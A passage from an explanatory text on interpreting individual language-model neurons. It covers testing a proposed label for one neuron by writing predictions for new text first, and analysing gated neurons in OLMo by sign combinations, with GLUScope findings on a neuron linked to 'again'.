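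The bottom tokens might help to decide whether neuron 257 responds to games or to machine-readable text. If they included words from fiction and conversation, the neuron might simply separate tables and logs from prose. But the published list includes only the top tokens, and R1's instructions were to leave out bottom tokens that seemed generic. A histogram also counts every vocabulary entry once, so it can't show how the neuron behaves on real passages, where a few hundred common tokens make up much of the text.

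**Predict the neuron's response to new text.** This tests the label itself, and the researcher should write down the predictions before running the model. Four kinds of text would separate the main possibilities for neuron 257. The table shows how the six heads' effect on the neuron should differ from its level in an ordinary news article:

| Text | If it responds to games | If it responds to machine-readable text | If it responds only to glitch tokens |
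|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a role-playing game, in full sentences | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| Server log without game terms or glitch tokens | About the same | Higher | About the same |
| Shop product data with the glitch tokens removed | About the same | Higher | About the same |
| News article with `"]=>` inserted several times | About the same | Perhaps slightly higher | Higher |

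If the neuron's value rises on both the rules and the log, the label "game mechanics" is correct but too narrow, even though every token it was based on was reasonable.

Testing predictions can also miss a garbage detector. A random sample of web pages contains few server logs or product dumps, so the neuron might never activate and seem to have no function unless the researcher deliberately includes such text. The neuron's final activation is a poor measure on its own, because it also depends on the current token, the other six heads and the bias. A neuron may stay below its threshold even when the surrounding text has raised its pre-activation as predicted. Gibson avoided this problem by replacing the current token with " the" and measuring the six heads' effect, but the result then applies only to the path through those heads.

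### Gated neurons

The procedure needs changes for models such as Llama and OLMo, whose neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two values. With a gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and a second input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, the activation is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

Swish resembles GELU. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative values to small negative ones, never below about −0.28. The neuron's activation is therefore positive when both dot products are positive and also when both are negative. For example, dot products of 3 and 2 give an activation of about 5.7, and −1 and −6 give about 1.6. A single list of top-activating tokens mixes the two cases, although the inputs that cause them may have nothing in common.

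Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to separate these cases. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts and recorded each neuron's strongest examples for each of the four combinations of signs. Neuron 9634 in the last layer has output weights that promote the word "again", while both of its input vectors point away from "again". The two input vectors are so similar that Gerstner and Schütze expected their dot products with the neuron's input to usually have the same sign, but 67.7% of the time the gate was positive and the other value negative. Someone looking only at the weights would correctly connect the neuron with "again" but get the wrong idea of how it usually behaves.

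The connection to "again" is clear only when both values are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time. In those cases, the strongest examples often come just before "again", for instance on "once". Their activations reach at most 1.58, whereas the neuron's activations overall range from −5.12 to 3.48. An ordinary list would start with the larger positive values, where Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern. The two strongest examples there are "door" and the last part of "volcanoes". The activations linked to "again" are small partly because the gate can't go below −0.28. An activation of 1.58 therefore requires the other dot product to be about −5.7 or lower, which is a strong response from one of the neuron's two inputs.

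Gating also means that the effects of two tokens no longer add up. Suppose one token adds 2 to the gate's dot product and nothing to the other, while a second token does the reverse. Either token alone gives an activation of 0, but together they give about 3.5. Neither would appear in a list that ranked tokens by the activation they cause on their own. A researcher can still make a separate list for each input vector, but glitch tokens might fill one of these lists without activating the neuron, because their dot product with the other vector could be close to zero or have the opposite sign.
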